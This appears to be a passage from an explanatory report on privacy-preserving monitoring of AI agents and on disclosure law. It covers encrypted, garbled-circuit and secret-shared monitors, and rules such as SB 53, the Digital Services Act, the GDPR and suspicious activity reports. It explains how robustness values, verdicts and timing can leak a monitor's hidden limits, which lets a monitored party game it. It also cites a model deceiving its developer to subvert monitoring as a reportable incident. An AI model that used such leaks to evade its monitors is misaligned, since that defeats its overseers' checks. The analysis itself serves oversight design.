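Banno's method can compare a reading with a fixed limit, but it cannot efficiently multiply encrypted values. A rule about safe driving needs multiplication because the safe distance to the car in front depends on the squares of both cars' speeds. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines two encryption schemes. One is fast at addition and multiplication, and the other, which Banno's method also uses, is better suited to logic.

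Between the two, the server has to convert an encrypted number, such as the actual distance minus the safe distance, into an encrypted bit that indicates whether the number is positive. This conversion takes most of the time. The server has the range of possible values, so it can scale the values and process only the leading 24 of 64 bits. This cut the total time by about 30 per cent.

With the better algorithm for each rule, checking each reading took 0.25 to 0.52 seconds for the glucose rules and 0.51 seconds for the driving rule. Waga and colleagues compare this with a driver's reaction time and conclude that it is probably fast enough for warnings. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres in 0.51 seconds, so the monitor would be poorly suited to automatic braking.

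With Block, the older system is faster on rules that both systems can handle. On the same computer, it took 0.10 seconds for the rule about staying at 70 or above, while the newer system took 0.32. But the newer system needs only one bit for each comparison instead of nine for each reading, which reduces the machine for that rule from 10,524 states to 703. The newer system could also run two rules for which the older one ran out of memory.

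In the driving example, the cars encrypt their positions and speeds with a public key, and a digital road sign uses the private key to decrypt the verdict and displays a warning. An AI operator could similarly have the agent's software encrypt the trace and a separate device decrypt the verdict, so the agent would learn nothing until the operator reacted. The server and the device holding the key would have to stay independent, because together they could decrypt the whole trace.

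### A score instead of a verdict

Some monitors return a robustness value, a number that says by how much a trace satisfies or violates a rule. It is common in signal temporal logic, or STL, whose formulas compare measurements with thresholds. A monitor calculates the value as follows:

- For "x is at most c", the value at a reading is c − x. For "x is at least c", it is x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
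- "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they cover.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest.

A positive result means that the trace satisfies the rule, and a negative result means that it violates the rule. Zero is inconclusive.

Suppose a drone must always fly at 50 km/h or less, and its three speed readings are 42, 47 and 45. The robustness value is

min(50 − 42, 50 − 47, 50 − 45) = min(8, 3, 5) = 3

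The drone complied with a margin of 3 km/h. If the second reading had been 53, the values would be 8, −3 and 5, and the result would be −3.

An operator who knows these readings and that the rule is a speed limit can add 3 to the highest speed and get the exact limit of 50. A verdict of "satisfied" would have shown only that the limit is at least 47. If the limit could be any whole number from 1 to 128, identifying it for certain would take at least seven yes-or-no verdicts, but only one robustness value. An operator who doesn't know what kind of rule applies learns less, because a minimum speed of 39 would also give a value of 3 for this trace. Returning the number to the system still discloses how far the trace is from the boundary, which a yes-or-no verdict does not.

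Koll, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring in the Dark*, calculate robustness values with garbled circuits, the encrypted gates that the hidden-specification protocol also uses. One party enters the trace, the other enters the formula, and both learn the value. The circuit's wiring can be public because the formula is part of the input. The circuit can evaluate any STL formula whose operators are nested no deeper than an agreed limit. Starting from the last reading, it fills in a table with a row for each reading and a column for each part of the formula. Both parties also learn the maximum trace length and the maximum formula depth, but either can pad a shorter input.

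Koll and colleagues argue for hiding the formula partly because drone operators who knew it might game the monitor. Giving those operators the robustness value works against this aim. The security guarantee doesn't prevent the disclosure, because it covers only what the parties learn beyond the agreed output.

The number is more useful when a company pays an outside laboratory to test a design, which is the other main use they describe. A value near zero shows that a test came close to a failure, and software can use that to choose the next test. For live monitoring, a designer could change the circuit to output only the sign, or give the number to the monitor alone.

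The duration of a calculation could also reveal something about the formula, because some formulas need more steps than others. Koll and colleagues recommend that a commercial version always run for the same number of steps.

Their protocol also needs a fixed maximum trace length. They timed whole traces, not single events, and a trace of ten readings with a formula of depth 3 took about one second. The time grew exponentially with the size of the inputs, and they consider live monitoring impractical beyond about 50 readings and simple formulas. Building the circuit took nearly a week for the longest traces and deeper formulas, though the parties need to build it only once. They estimated from simulations that dedicated hardware could make the method much faster, but they did not build the hardware.

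### Splitting the trace among three monitors

The hidden-specification protocol and the encrypted methods are slow because their cryptography requires a lot of computation. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by using several monitors, each of which gets only a share of the trace. All three researchers behind the hidden-specification protocol also worked on this paper.

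In the tested version, three monitors use a scheme Adi Shamir invented in 1979. To share the number 7, the System picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 5x. It gives each monitor one of the line's values at 1, 2 and 3. The table shows how the monitors can calculate with two secrets.

| | Secret | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number, 7 + 5x | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
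| Second number, 4 + 2x | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Each monitor adds its shares | 11 | 18 | 25 | 32 |
| Each monitor multiplies its shares | 28 | 72 | 136 | 220 |

The sums lie on a new line with the value 11 at zero, so the monitors have added the secrets without learning them. The products lie on a parabola with the value 28 at zero. Three points are enough to determine a parabola, but after another multiplication they might not be, so the monitors exchange messages that turn the products back into points on a line. Comparisons, such as whether a count is below a limit, need more messages because the monitors first have to convert the shared number into shared bits. (The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.)

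Each event takes three steps.

1. The System splits its observation and sends one share to each monitor.
2. The monitors calculate shares of the verdict and of the rule's new state.
3. They combine the shares of the verdict, but leave the state split for the next event.

Every monitor has the whole rule, which is hidden only from the System. Three organisations therefore have to keep the rule secret instead of one, although none of them can read the trace alone.

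Any two of these monitors could read everything by pooling their shares. Given 12 and 17, they would see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its value at zero must be 7. The version whose speed was measured is therefore private only if no two of the three monitors collude. The paper's proofs give a stronger guarantee, requiring only one honest monitor, but they assume a type of sharing in which nobody can learn anything without all the shares.

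Karimi and colleagues are also inconsistent about who learns the verdict. They define the problem so that both sides learn it. When they describe a round, the monitors report violations to an outside observer, but their printed program sends the verdict to the System after every event. An operator who wants to hide the boundary would have to change that program.

### The measured gain

The next table compares the new method with the hidden-specification protocol, using the 1,024-bit times for the latter.

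| Rule | Three monitors, per event | Hidden-specification protocol, per event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with ten doors | 0.070 s | 18.94 s | About 270 |
| 300 locks | 0.432 s | 19.96 s | About 46 |

Karimi and colleagues report that their method is 100 to 250 times faster for the building and 14 to 112 times faster for the locks. They appear to have divided 18 seconds by their own times for systems of very different sizes, so the ratios in the table are a fairer comparison. The speedup is smaller for the locks because their rule needs far more logic on individual bits. An event took 0.18 seconds with 1,000 doors and 1.27 seconds with 1,000 locks.

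The new method also reduced communication, to about 13 kilobytes per event in the ten-door building from roughly 10 megabytes with the hidden-specification protocol. On a glucose rule from Banno's tests, it took 0.078 seconds, which Karimi and colleagues describe as matching Banno's faster algorithm, so a patient gains little speed from having three monitors for such simple rules.

The speed requires three parties that will not collude against the System. If one company runs all three monitors, anyone with access to two of the computers can read the trace. A bank could give one share each to its regulator, an auditing firm and a consumer group, but it would also have to trust them to follow the protocol. Karimi and colleagues mention ways to detect cheating monitors, which would add overhead.

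### Who learns what

| Method | Who knows the rule | Who can read the trace | Who learns the result | Dishonesty tolerated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banno and colleagues | Server | Client | Client | The client may break the protocol to learn the rule; the server must follow it | 0.002 to 0.18 s per reading, with the better algorithm for each rule |
| Waga and colleagues | Server | Client | Whoever holds the private key | No separate analysis; the method builds on Banno's protocol | 0.25 to 0.52 s per reading, with the better algorithm for each rule |
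| Koll and colleagues | The party that checks | The party that is checked | Both, as a robustness value | Both may be curious but must follow the protocol | About 1 s for a whole trace of ten readings |
| Karimi and colleagues | Every monitor | The System | Monitors, System or an outside observer, depending on the passage | All must follow the protocol; in the tests, no two monitors may pool shares | 0.06 to 1.27 s per event |

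None of these four papers tests its method on a language-model agent. The experiments use simulated patients, a driving simulator, random signals, and models of buildings, locks and a moving car. For most agents, speed would not be the main obstacle.

The harder problem is converting an agent's work into input these methods can use. All four take numbers or bits, so software on the agent's side would have to turn tool calls and messages into fixed fields before encrypting or splitting them. If that software converts something incorrectly, a monitor that can't read the trace is unlikely to detect the error. Kekatos and colleagues could read the tools' names, which is how they found that their script had counted calls to Slack tools as approvals. An operator who hides the trace from the monitor should have someone test the conversion beforehand on sample traces that contain no private data.

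## Laws that require, limit or forbid disclosure

The law sometimes determines how much an operator can or must disclose about a monitor. Some laws require companies to publish their safety practices or explain a decision to the person it affects. Other laws forbid a company from telling that person what it concluded.

Suppose Lena, a freelance designer, uses an AI agent to pay her bills. The agent tries to send 6,000 (euros or dollars, depending on the law) to a printing firm that has just changed banks. A monitor at her payment provider treats the new account number as a sign of fraud and stops the payment. The invoice is genuine, so the monitor is wrong. Lena needs to know why the payment failed and how to correct the mistake. An auditor would need the rule the monitor applied and many such cases, while the public mainly needs to know whether the provider's monitoring works.

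### California: publish, redact and keep the original

California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, is mainly about disclosure to the public. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including

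- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- the measures it takes against the resulting risks, and how it reviews whether they are adequate
- the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a developer does not have to publish the score at which its classifier blocks a request. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. It requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

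A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. For example, it might write, "We removed the alarm threshold because it would help attackers avoid detection." Readers would then know that a threshold exists and could question why the developer hid it. But a developer that writes its framework in vague terms has no redactions to justify.

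The five-year rule preserves evidence for an investigation, and the Attorney General is the enforcer, according to a summary from the California Legislature (2025). The disclosure rules do not require anyone outside the company to compare the full text with the published version, so a bad redaction could go unnoticed for years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office must produce a yearly report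 with anonymised totals.

SB 53 would not help Lena. It deals with risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Her payment provider probably isn't a frontier developer. The company that made the agent's underlying model may be one. If so, it must publish contact information, but SB 53 doesn't require it to explain a stopped payment.

### Illinois: an auditor who reads the full text

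Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires regular independent safety audits of frontier models. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. A developer that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to comply.

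The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the yearly audit as follows.

1. The developer hires an auditor with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies.
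3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The report also describes the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

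The grounds for redaction and the duty to explain each one are the same as in California. Because these rules are in the same section of the Act as the duties the auditor checks, the audit should cover whether each redaction was necessary, a routine check that SB 53 lacks.

The developer also redacts the auditor's report before the public or the state sees it. The Act provides for a redacted version even when the agency or the Attorney General asks for access. A developer could therefore remove the details of a criticism on security grounds, and the next year's auditor might be the first outsider to question the redaction. The ban on notes could also make it hard for an auditor to recheck a figure after leaving the building.

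The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. If the framework doesn't commit the developer to a low rate of false alarms, the auditor can find full compliance even if the monitor often stops harmless work.

Like SB 53, the Illinois law does not cover Lena's case, because it defines catastrophic risk in the same way. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so Lena could not use it to sue for an explanation.

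### Reasons for a user whose content is restricted

The EU's Digital Services Act gives rights to individual users. Article 17, in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union, applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. If a host restricts a user because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms, it owes that user a statement of reasons. Restrictions include removing a post, making it less visible, withholding money and suspending an account. The statement must contain

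- the restriction, with its duration and territorial scope where relevant
- the facts the host relied on, including whether it acted on someone's complaint or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the content is supposed to break, and why the host thinks it does
- the ways to contest the decision

All of this must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", so that the user can make effective use of those remedies. A notice that gave only a category such as `cyber` would fall short, because it would not say which facts counted or why they broke the terms. (It is unsettled whether an AI chatbot is a hosting service, so the AI companies' notices may not have to meet this standard.)

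The host must give the statement by the day the restriction starts, however it imposed the restriction. It therefore can't demote a user's posts without telling the user, which would be like silently switching a user to a different AI model. The few exceptions include mass deceptive advertising and cases where the host has no contact details for the user. Article 17 has no general exception for trade secrets, but it doesn't require the host to reveal a classifier's threshold. The host must keep a complainant's identity secret unless disclosing it is strictly necessary.

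Users of online platforms have at least six months to complain to the platform about the decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so the platform can't leave it to software alone. Users can also go to court or turn to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind either side. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and outside-review duties unless they run a very large platform.

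Platforms must also send their decisions and statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public, searchable database. Providers must publish a report at least once a year on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Of these laws' requirements, this comes closest to requiring disclosure of the share of alarms that are false, which the AI companies leave out.

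Article 17 doesn't apply to Lena's stopped transfer. It covers the "suspension, termination or other restriction of monetary payments", but only when the restriction is a response to content. Her payment provider stopped the transfer because of an account number and made no judgement about content she had posted. If a video site withheld her advertising income because it thought one of her videos broke its rules, it would owe her a statement.

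### An automated decision and a claimed trade secret

Lena has a better chance under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

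The information the company had given her was also suspicious, because it included a score that showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

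The Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A monitor's explanation would probably fail this test if it were based on a simpler formula that did not decide the case, which is a risk with decision certificates.

A person needs to understand a decision to contest it, so the judges did not treat the formula as a sufficient explanation. Neither an algorithm nor a description of every step is concise and clear enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, suggests that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

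Such an explanation can reveal a hidden limit or keep it secret, as can the remedies for a refused deletion. Suppose the provider's monitor stops any payment above €5,000 to a new account. The provider could tell Lena that the same payment would have succeeded if it had gone to an account she had used before. That would keep the amount hidden, but it might not be enough if she wanted to argue that the limit was unreasonable.

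If the provider claims that the limit is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much Lena may see. The authority's members and staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. The Court also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first, as Austria's generally did.

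Under this arrangement, the limit can stay secret, even from Lena, while an independent official checks whether it exists, whether it deserves protection and whether the provider's explanation matches it. This works only if someone at the authority can understand the monitor, which may be difficult if it is a neural network.

The right has limits that could exclude Lena:

- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. If an employee reviewed the alarm and made the real decision, the rule would not apply.
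- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her. The Vienna case shows that the sum can be small, but a payment that goes through the next morning may not qualify.
- The data must be about a person. If the customer were a large company, the invoice and account number would usually fall outside the GDPR.

She also has to ask. Unlike the statement of reasons under the Digital Services Act, this explanation doesn't arrive automatically with the refusal.

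### Reports that the customer must not know about

American banks must by law keep the most serious findings of their transaction monitors secret. The Bank Secrecy Act and the rules of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, require a bank to file a suspicious activity report on a completed or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect, for example, that the transaction involves money from crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. Software typically raises the first alarm, and staff then investigate. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the facts, and must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years.

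A bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has done so. FinCEN's rule (31 CFR 1020.320) also forbids the bank to disclose any information that would reveal the report's existence. Wilful violations can be crimes. The bank may show the report to FinCEN, law enforcement and the regulators who examine the bank, so they can check its work, but the customer cannot. If someone subpoenas the report in a private lawsuit, the bank must withhold it and notify FinCEN.

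These reports are secret because a customer who learned of one could move the money, destroy records or threaten the employee who wrote it. But the secrecy harms innocent customers, who can't correct a report they don't know about.

Banks must also avoid revealing a report by accident. If a bank told every unreported customer that it had not reported them, its silence toward the others would reveal that it had reported them, much as the database auditor's refusals revealed information. When FinCEN issued its *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* rule in 2010, it therefore asked banks to also keep confidential any document stating that they had filed no report.

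The ban covers the report but not every fact behind it. Lena's bank could tell her that the account number was new and ask her to confirm the invoice, as long as this did not reveal a report. An AI system that writes such messages should therefore have no access to the reports or to log entries that mention them. Lena's own agent must not receive information about a report either, since telling the agent would in practice mean telling her.

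If the bank's staff recognise the alarm as a mistake, they have no reason to file a report. If they make the same mistake as the monitor, they may report her $6,000 payment, and she will have no way to contest it. The duty to report would not arise for a $600 payment or apply to a software company that runs the agent but is not a financial institution.

European law can allow similar secrecy. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislation restrict the right to an explanation where this is necessary and proportionate for certain aims. Such legislation need not require telling people about the restriction if doing so could defeat its purpose.

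### Logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, and a national authority can request access. Article 12 doesn't give the public, or a person affected by a decision, a right to see the logs.

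For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. A company could therefore keep a log that satisfies the general wording but omits, for example, the link between an approval and a payment. Nobody could check Lena's case without that link.

The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Credit scoring of individuals is on the list, but the entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the monitor that stopped Lena's payment would probably be exempt.

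### What each audience receives

The table shows what each rule provides in the cases it covers.

| Rule | Person affected | Auditor or authority | Public | Who can check the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No individual explanation | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports | Redacted framework and model reports | The Attorney General, if there is an investigation |
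| Illinois SB 315 | No individual explanation | Full text for the auditor; redacted audit report for the state | Redacted framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | The auditor, every year from 2028 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Reasons by the day the restriction starts | The user's case, if there is a complaint or lawsuit | Statements without personal data, from platforms | Platform staff, outside dispute bodies and courts |
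| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation on request | The information that the company claims is secret | Nothing about the individual case | The data protection authority or a court |
| US suspicious activity rules | Nothing that would reveal a report | The full report | Nothing about the individual case | FinCEN and bank regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No right to the logs | The logs, on request | No right to the logs | National authorities |

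The European rule that best fits Lena's problem is Article 79 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, an ordinary payments law from 2015. When a provider refuses a payment order, it must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal, unless another law forbids this. Lena could then confirm the printer's new account number and send the payment again without learning anything about the monitor's other rules.

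Even this depends on where the monitor runs. If the company that operates Lena's agent had blocked the tool call on its own servers, the payment provider would have received no order to refuse, so Article 79 would not apply. Unless the GDPR gave her a right to an explanation, Lena would have to rely on her contract with that company.
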